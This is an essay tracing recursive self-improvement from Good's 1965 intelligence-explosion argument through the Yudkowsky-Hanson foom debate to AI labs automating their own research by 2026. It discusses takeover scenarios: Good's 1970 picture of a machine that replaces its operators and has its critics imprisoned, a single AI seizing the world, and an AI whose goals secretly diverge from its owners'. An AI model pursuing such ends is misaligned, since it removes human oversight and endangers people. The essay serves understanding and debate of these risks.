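# How recursive self-improvement went from feared scenario to stated goal of AI companies

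## I. J. Good's 1965 argument and his change of mind

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. The British statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He expected machine intelligence to rise rapidly as a result, and called this an "intelligence explosion". For decades people discussed the idea mostly in fiction, popular books and internet forums. Several leading AI companies now treat a version of it as a goal.

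Most writers use "recursive self-improvement" both for a system that edits its own code and for one that builds a separate new system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the "self" as purely structural, meaning that AI improves the process that produces AI.

Using AI as a tool differs from recursive self-improvement. A programmer who asks a chatbot for a few lines of code may save an hour, but the chatbot stays the same. The difference is a little smaller if the programmer works at an AI company and the code helps train the next chatbot, because the tool has then contributed to its own replacement. The difference disappears if AI does all of the work without the programmer.

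Writers disagree about how much of that range counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds that "we are not there yet." The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term for the whole range, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so on his usage RSI began years ago.

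Most of what AI companies do today lies in between. Anthropic describes its own path in stages: first people pasted snippets from chatbots into their files, then agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) wrote whole files, and now agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives the date of the last stage, "closing the loop," as "20XX?"

When AI does only part of the research, the remaining work limits how much the whole project speeds up. If writing code takes a third of a project's time and AI cuts that third to nothing, the other two-thirds remain, so the project runs at most one and a half times as fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the claim that AI assists research from the claim that better AI assists it more, and both from the much stronger claim that the process can become autonomous enough to keep itself going.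 Plenty of "self-improvement" also leaves the model unchanged, as when a model revises its own answer. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) therefore separates such bounded refinement from the open-ended kind.

Good had full automation in mind, and observers disagree about whether today's middle ground will lead there. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that held a workshop on the question in July 2025, reports that some see current practice as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

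### The argument

Good spent the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, where he worked as Alan Turing's chief statistician and helped develop the theory behind Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and died in 2009. The filmmaker James Barrat tells Good's life story in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*.

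Related ideas were already about. The timeline in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1949 described a critical size above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers." Good offered a compact reason why this should happen:

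1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself.
4. An intelligence explosion then follows, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first line is a definition and the second is hard to deny. The third needs a small addition, which the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the machine, and the machine designs better than they do, then it can design something better than anything people can design, including itself.

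The step from the third line to the fourth is a problem because an explosion takes many rounds of improvement, and Good never spells out the repetition, which Ord calls implicit. He does address one way the process might stop. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

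### The step Good did not argue for

A harder problem is that Good assumes, without argument, that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Chalmers calls this assumption a "proportionality thesis", the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most promising point for an opponent to attack.

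Good's argument could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if greater intelligence does not make a system a better designer, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than its maker, as Good said, but there is no explosion because the total gain levels off at about 21%.

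Ord starts from a standard equation for the same question, $dA/dt = kA^r$, where $A$ is the AI's capability, $k$ is a constant, and $r$ measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If $r$ is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last (about 1.4 times as long when $r$ is ½). If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the equation capability reaches infinity at a fixed date.

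Which is it? In one family of models that Ord describes, borrowed from the economics of growth, $r$ equals $1 + λ - β$. The first Greek letter, λ, stands for how much additional researchers add, and it falls below 1 when they duplicate one another's work. The second, β, stands for how quickly ideas get harder to find. More efficient AI means more AI researchers on the same chips, so improvement feeds itself. Good's assumption holds in this model only if λ is at least as large as β, and nothing in his paper bears on that. (Strictly speaking, $A$ in this model is the computing efficiency of the AI. Nobody has an agreed measure of its intelligence.)

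The time each round takes also matters. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round shrinks toward zero fast enough. If designing and training a new system always takes at least, say, a month, that cannot happen, although growth may still be faster than exponential.

Still, Good's argument only requires machines to leave people far behind, not to improve without limit, so the returns only have to hold up for long enough to do that. Chalmers suggests that a hundred steps might be enough. A hundred gains of 10% would multiply the starting level almost 14,000 times. He also shows that the argument works without a single scale of intelligence, as long as some skill, such as programming, helps to create systems with more of that skill, and other abilities we care about rise along with it.

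*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) casts doubt on Good's conclusion. Its model compares the gains AI brings to research with the rate at which research gets harder. Improvement starts to amplify itself when the gains outweigh the added difficulty, not at any particular level of intelligence. So a very intelligent machine might not set off this process if the easy discoveries had run out, and a less intelligent one might be enough if they had not. Good's argument gives a reason to expect that machines could take over the design of machines, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as he claimed.

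### Why not just make more people?

B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if one could be built, a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

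Good gives no calculation for the factor of two, and it is best read as a guess. Chalmers much later developed the stronger part of the reply by asking which ways of making intelligence people can readily improve. They can usually improve programs and learning algorithms, but not ordinary reproduction, since, as he observes, better sex does not lead to genius babies. Bowden was comparing the price of two finished products, while Good was interested in what the machine could become. Chalmers adds that a faithful software copy of a human brain is an exception, because better copying would not make it more intelligent, so much still depends on how people build the first machine.

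### A hope with a condition attached

Good meant this as an argument for building the machine. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He does not say there what threatens survival. Barrat takes him to mean the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, problems so complex that only better thinking could solve them. Good writes that the machines would create social problems but might solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men."

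An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100 billion pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes." But he added that "the sign is uncertain" and mentioned that the human race might become redundant. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the year 2000.

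Good ends the famous passage by writing that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." This safeguard is odd because Good expects the machine to supply the method for controlling it, so people would have to trust the machine before they could check it. He also does not explain how to make it docile in the first place.

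Many readers have never seen the condition. Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, and Barrat complains that writers on the subject almost always do the same. Good himself leaves it out when he repeats the line about the last invention in his conclusions.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good had written about the danger of human extinction before 1965. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM, mainly about perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. Near the end of the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagines a machine costing $100 million that is good enough to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he writes, and people will hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race," depending on how the machines handle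 the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

In the lecture, Good also worried about the speed of the transition, a concern he left out of the famous 1965 passage. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it neared some critical size. If so, the world would go from having no very good machines to many superb ones in a very short time. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take between 13 and 30 years.

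By 1962 Good was thinking about the side effects of intelligent machines. In an essay called "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence," which Barrat quotes, he wrote that the machines could give useful political and economic advice, and would have to in order to make up for the problems they would cause. He expected overpopulation once disease was gone, and unemployment once the main machines had designed cheap robots.

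Good sounded more worried after 1965. Muehlhauser quotes a 1970 article in which Good called for an association to study the dangers and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He no longer thought people could rely on switching off the power. He argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, later replace them with robots, and have its critics ridiculed or even imprisoned. People would need to watch the machines' "motivation," as they do with politicians.

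The reversal came in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it playfully, in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Years later his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and then found him a copy of the biography among Good's papers. Readers know it through Barrat's book. In it Good quotes the opening line of his 1965 paper, attributes it to the Cold War, and says he now suspects that "survival" should read "extinction." He writes that because of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over," and he compares people to lemmings.

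That passage is only a few sentences in a light-hearted document, and Good, a statistician, chose the careful word "suspects". Pendleton's recollection makes it harder to dismiss as a joke. I find it more telling that Good took back so little of his original argument.

Good still expected an intelligence explosion. In 1965 he had argued that a good outcome depended on whether the machine was docile. By 1998 he had lost faith in the people building it, because he believed they would not stop while their rivals continued.

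### Vinge's essay

Few academics took up Good's paper when it appeared. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the argument to a wider audience with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge quoted Good's passage, including its condition, but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences." He argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Good gave much the same reason for his own pessimism five years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for a sudden explosion in the debates that began in 2008, later opened a long paper with Good's paragraph.

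## The case for and against a sudden takeoff, 2008 to 2014

Yudkowsky, who now calls for a halt to AI development, began by trying to start an intelligence explosion. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which he published on January 1, 2000, when he was 20, proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can redesign itself repeatedly, each time using the intelligence it has gained. He set 2010 as the target date and said he would prefer 2005.

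Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying resembled Good's in 1965. He thought nanotechnology, machinery built molecule by molecule, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman mind in place before anyone used nanotechnology in a war. The plan called for open-source software, an AI industry that would grow up around it, and a nonprofit institute to pay for the final stage. If American laws got in the way, the programmers might have to move to Australia or even China.

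Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He soon dropped the idea of an open-source industry because he had come to think a private research team could design the seed AI with fewer resources. In an early notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, the Singularity Institute gave its long-term purpose as "designing, developing, and teaching" the seed AI.

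The institute meant to build the machine itself but never came close. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 to help with the work and canceled it in 2003.

MIRI's 2024 strategy update says that the founders had assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and that the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Yudkowsky's own writings show a more gradual change. In 2000 it occurred to him that people might want an AI not to kill them even if nothing was objectively right or wrong. He recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that this looked like a minor hole in his theory. He tried to fix it partly because Brian Atkins was funding the work and presumably would not want an AI to kill him.

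By June 2001 safety had become a separate design problem. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, but he still meant to go ahead. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says he did not look back at his 1997 AI proposals until late 2002, when he concluded that they would have ended in disaster, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, and decided he was not ready to write code.

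Yudkowsky still hoped to build the machine eventually. MIRI's mission statement for 2013 still included creating a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary." *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that this was MIRI's real plan at the time, while a commenter who spent years around MIRI's researchers remembers mostly alignment research and efforts to build a field. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says the project need not be in "MIRI's basement", but its members would have to take safety seriously from the ground up.

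All of this depended on whether one small project could get far ahead of everyone else. If it could, how careful its team was might decide whether the world survived.

### Hanson's UberTool

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought such a lead was very unlikely. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, briefly in June 2008 and at length that November and December. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion inside a single AI project.

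Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and plans to spend millions improving them. It will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries, and "basically 'take over the world.'" Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

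The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. The team used its own tools to make better tools, years before most people understood why this was useful. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

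Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had traveled forward in time and seen modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If so, a secretive company cuts itself off from most of the insights it needs.

Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead. The gap is wider when success depends on a few crucial design choices, for example, and narrower when information leaks or rivals share standards and trade with each other. He thought the world economy's growth rate had changed substantially at most three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Farmers and factory owners did not keep the gains to themselves, mainly because information had become harder to contain. He admitted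 that some earlier winners took everything, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. But he could not recall a small team that had suddenly gained great power from tools that improved one another.

Hanson still expected enormous change, as Yudkowsky did. He extrapolated from past growth spurts to an economy that might double every month or so. The two disagreed about whether one project could keep the gains for itself.

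Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart example in a later post, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive." Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity" to Hanson's list, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not. As for sharing, he expected AI projects with different values to cooperate less than Engelbart did with his fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams do.

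Engelbart is only one example, and his group could not copy its best engineers, while an AI project could copy its AI. But copies of a researcher do not replace a large community of users. If many of the necessary small insights come from seeing what goes wrong in factories, offices and hospitals, even a brilliant team working in isolation would have to wait for them.

### The part that never changed

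Yudkowsky's main argument starts with evolution. Natural selection produced cats, which are immensely complicated, but it remained a simple process of mutation, recombination and reproduction. Cats did nothing to improve that process. Only a few inventions, such as cells and sex, changed how evolution searched for new designs, and biologists divide the history of life into epochs around them.

He saw the same pattern in human history. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, and writing and science improve how people think, but the human brain has hardly changed since people began farming. As Yudkowsky put it, the first person to invent Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, did not become a perfect user of it.

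An AI that could rewrite its own code could improve the process that was making the improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received grows by $10 each year. If the owner buys more bonds with the money, the yearly payments grow too. In his notation, $y = mt$ becomes $dy/dt = my$, so linear growth becomes exponential.

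He did not think anyone could really describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like that, and he did not think feedback guaranteed success. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on itself, but it gets a single boost of perhaps 50% and then stops. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, modified its own rules of thumb and for a while got better at modifying them, but then it ran out of steam. (Eight years earlier Yudkowsky had called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI.)

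So he expected a self-improving AI either to "flatline" or to go foom. A gradual rise at a pace comfortable for humans would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely. As evidence that returns hold up, he argued that blind natural selection had apparently improved the brains of human ancestors without hitting diminishing returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

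The evidence from human ancestors stops at the human level, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on what happens beyond it. He conceded that returns might diminish for intelligent design even though they had not for evolution, but he considered this a small loophole. The mathematics also allows more intermediate outcomes than he suggested. In Ord's equation, any value of $r$ between 0 and 1, a wide range, gives growth that neither stops nor runs off to infinity. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that such growth might still be much too fast for people to follow, because the equation doesn't specify whether a unit of time is a day or a decade.

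Yudkowsky also thought Hanson was wrong to plot output against time. He wanted to compare the effort put into design with the quality of the resulting designs.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory of his own, while Hanson was using well-tested ideas from social science about how innovation spreads. He also thought the theory fit history poorly. By his reading, it implied that the arrival of human culture raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but he thought the three jumps were of similar size. It also seemed to attribute farming to writing, although few early farmers could read and what people wrote did little to improve farming.

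Hanson later pointed out that growth had opened up new channels for growth before. Yudkowsky replied that this particular feedback loop had never existed, so extending the old trend was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle this with the history they had. Hanson's three growth spurts are a tiny sample, and all of them happened with unmodified human brains. But if past cases don't count because none involved recursive self-improvement, Yudkowsky has to defend his prediction almost entirely on theory.

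They also disagreed about how much a very intelligent machine could do with few resources. Yudkowsky thought an AI might order custom proteins through the mail and use them to build molecular machinery. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence this assumed, since a "week-old box" that had affected the world only by buying a few proteins would know enough to build an industry more powerful than everyone else's combined. Even an AI that improved itself very quickly might be unable to do that if it needed experiments, factories or cooperation from people.

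### A rematch and a research question

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, this time on stage at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. Afterwards Hanson wrote that the main issue was how big and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general design of minds are. One huge insight could give its discoverer a decisive lead, while a thousand modest ones would probably come from many places.

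Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He now framed the central question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment," meaning how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it spends its thinking on getting more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms. The process can sustain itself if each unit invested eventually yields more than one, and it fades if each yields less.

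Yudkowsky went through evidence from human evolution, computer chips and chess programs, and he had a better reply to Hanson's use of past trends. His reply, which economists know as the Lucas critique, was that a pattern in old data can break when the underlying system changes, so a forecaster needs to understand what produced the pattern. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but he proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as explicit curves and say which curves history had already ruled out. He had argued in 2008 that gradual progress was nearly impossible, but now he was asking for a research program to find out how the returns behave.

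### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought the argument to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He put the speed of a takeoff into a short formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, and the left side is the rate at which it rises. $O$ is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. $R$ is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the optimization power or halving the recalcitrance doubles the rate.

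At first, people do nearly all of the work of improving an AI system. As the system gets better, it contributes more, until it reaches what Bostrom called the "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. From then on, each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

What happens then depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that the system starts at intelligence 1, does all the work of improving itself, and has optimization power equal to its intelligence (these numbers are illustrative, not Bostrom's). The table gives the time each doubling takes until intelligence reaches 16.

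| Recalcitrance | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| Falls as 1/intelligence | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |

With constant recalcitrance ($r = 1$ in Ord's equation), the system's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls ($r = 2$), intelligence becomes infinite at time 1, so the assumption must break down before then. If recalcitrance rises ($r = 0$), the additional effort and difficulty cancel out, and the system gains one unit of intelligence per unit of time forever.

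Nobody can use the formula to work out which case is real, because recalcitrance can't be measured independently. A researcher would have to calculate it by dividing the estimated effort that went into a system by how fast the system improved, which describes only past progress. Records from before the crossover might not help much, since easy improvements could run out or new ones could open up.

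The answer also depends on how people measure intelligence. Scoring the system in the first row by the number of times its intelligence has doubled turns exponential growth into a steady gain of one point every 0.69 time units, although the machine has done exactly the same things. The formula doesn't specify whether a time unit is an hour or ten years.

Bostrom therefore needed other arguments for his view that a slow takeoff, lasting decades or more, was unlikely. One was that recalcitrance might be low because only one insight was missing. If everything else was ready when someone found it, an AI could jump from below human level to far above it. Another was that large amounts of computing power might already be available to the first capable program. Both are possible, but they are predictions about AI research that the formula does not support.

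He also tied speed to Hanson's question about a single winner. A project six months ahead of its rivals would finish a week-long takeoff before they began, but a ten-year takeoff would give them time to copy it, hire away its staff or steal its work. In a 2014 post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom," Hanson accepted that machines would eventually be better than people at almost every mental task. But he found it implausible that one machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go within weeks from losing to a single person with ordinary tools to taking over the world.

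### What they expected AI to look like

Yudkowsky pictured a program that its designers understood and that could read and rewrite its own source code. He thought AI research lacked insight much more than hardware. In 2008 he guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, though he said the estimate had "no real numbers behind it." If he was right, a small team could surprise everyone, and a system could rebuild itself in an afternoon.

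Hanson gave much of his attention to brain emulations, software copies of scanned human brains. He also admired Lenat's Cyc project, in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought an intelligent system would need vast knowledge as well as a good design.

Today's most capable AI systems came from neither route. Companies train large neural networks on enormous collections of data, and most of what a model can do depends on billions of numbers set automatically during training. A model can't correct these numbers line by line as it might correct a program. Even a very clever model generally needs chips, data and a long training run to make a substantially better successor, which makes a takeoff over an afternoon harder to imagine. Yudkowsky was closer on one point, since a few general methods turned out to work for a very wide range of tasks. In Hanson's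 favor, the models first had to absorb a great mass of human writing.

Hanson still held his view in 2023, when he argued in a post called "AI Risk, Again" that the foom scenario required several unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find a way to improve itself that was far better than its rivals' methods and kept working over an enormous range. Its goals would then have to come to conflict with its owners' interests, and the owners would have to fail to notice until it was too late.

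## How AI companies made automated AI research a goal, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would build an AI system to do research on AI. It presented the project as a safety measure and set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

Developers at the time aligned AI models largely by training them to give answers that people rated highly. Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail for systems much smarter than people, because people could not reliably supervise them. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade. So they proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher," run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

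OpenAI's plan partly addressed the weakness in Good's safeguard, which required people to trust the machine before they could check it. The first automated researcher would be only about as capable as a person, so people would have a better chance of checking its work. The team also planned to use AI systems to help evaluate answers that people found hard to judge, and to search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside a model. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to see whether its tests detected them.

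The plan still required a system that could do machine learning research. OpenAI called alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem," and a system that can design and run alignment experiments can presumably also run experiments on making models more capable. The announcement did not propose a way to build a system that could do only the alignment research.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date," spread over four years, and gave itself the same four years to solve the core technical problems. The pledged amount would therefore become a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company bought more chips.

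The team lasted ten months. Its best-known experiment, from December 2023, used a small model to supervise a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. Anthropic gave its agents a version of this problem in 2026. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never delivered the 20%. Leike went to Anthropic to continue the work, including the attempt to automate alignment research.

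### From alignment research to all AI research

In 2025 companies began to talk about automating AI research in general. That May, Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, announced a working example called AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves computer programs. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models generate changes, and the system runs and scores each new version, then puts the most promising ones into the prompts for the next round.

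Among other things, AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do a matrix multiplication that Google uses in training Gemini. The operation became 23% faster, but the whole training run became about 1% shorter, so the operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the original training time.

Gemini helped make Gemini's training cheaper, a small but real case of AI improving the process that produces AI. DeepMind's researchers described the gains as moderate and noted that each cycle of improvement took months. AlphaEvolve also needs results that a computer can score, such as the speed of a program, and nobody has an automatic way to score whether a research direction is worth a year of work.

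Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a broader claim with less evidence in a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence." He wrote that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable." He didn't say what the systems had improved, or by how much.

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's internal goals were to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern would do research tasks under direction, while the researcher would carry out larger projects by itself. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal" but that the public ought to know about it.

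In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted an AI that did alignment research, and any wider research ability was a side effect. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." It now presented alignment as one benefit of the project, alongside cheaper AI and better defenses against dangerous systems.

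### What the companies have committed to

AI companies have made different commitments on recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI has set a target date for building a system that does research under human supervision, which is short of full RSI. It says its reasons for building such a system "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue."

Anthropic has not named a date. Its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, describes a trend that could end in full recursive self-improvement. It warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. Anthropic also wants developers to have the option of a pause they can verify. But like OpenAI, it is handing a growing share of its research to its own models.

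A few start-ups exist to pursue self-improving AI. Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of Salesforce, wants to build AI that improves itself and raised hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company with a similar name, is working on the hardware. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, earlier led work at Google on using AI to lay out computer chips. They hope that AI will design better chips, which will in turn be used to train better AI.

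Investors have now funded something like UberTool, the imaginary company in Hanson's 2008 argument. They need only expect the company to be valuable, so their funding is not evidence that its method works. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both began publishing detailed measurements of their own research in 2026.

### Eight times the code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

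Engineers also merged more code. The number of lines each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code went into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

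In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have with no AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based his estimate on the figure for lines of code instead. He assumed that the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, and he accounted for coding being only part of a researcher's job. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

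Anthropic itself was more cautious in August, saying that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These figures can all be roughly right, because a researcher who writes code much faster still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and someone has to review the code. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck.

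### Can Claude choose what to do next?

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean a real training run would become 52 times faster.

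Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic reviewed records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

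Anthropic had picked those moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. It repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge was not simply favoring Claude, but also that the 64% doesn't apply to a researcher's decisions in general. If a working day consisted only of these two kinds of moments, the researcher's choice would have to leave room for improvement in over two-thirds of them for the model to choose better more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same test.

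Anthropic argues that AI research rarely depends on great new ideas. It says most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is good at this. This is its reply to the possible objection that choosing the right problem matters most, and that without that ability Claude is only a capable assistant. Hanson also stressed the importance of small insights in 2008, as a reason why no single project would get far ahead. But if one company's agents can produce a large share of those insights, the need for many small insights does less to prevent a runaway leader than he thought.

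### From code to a share of the research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more direct estimate of the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. It estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. It also measured how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides up its computing power.

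According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by how much human working time they take, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. So the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the research runs without people, and it doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

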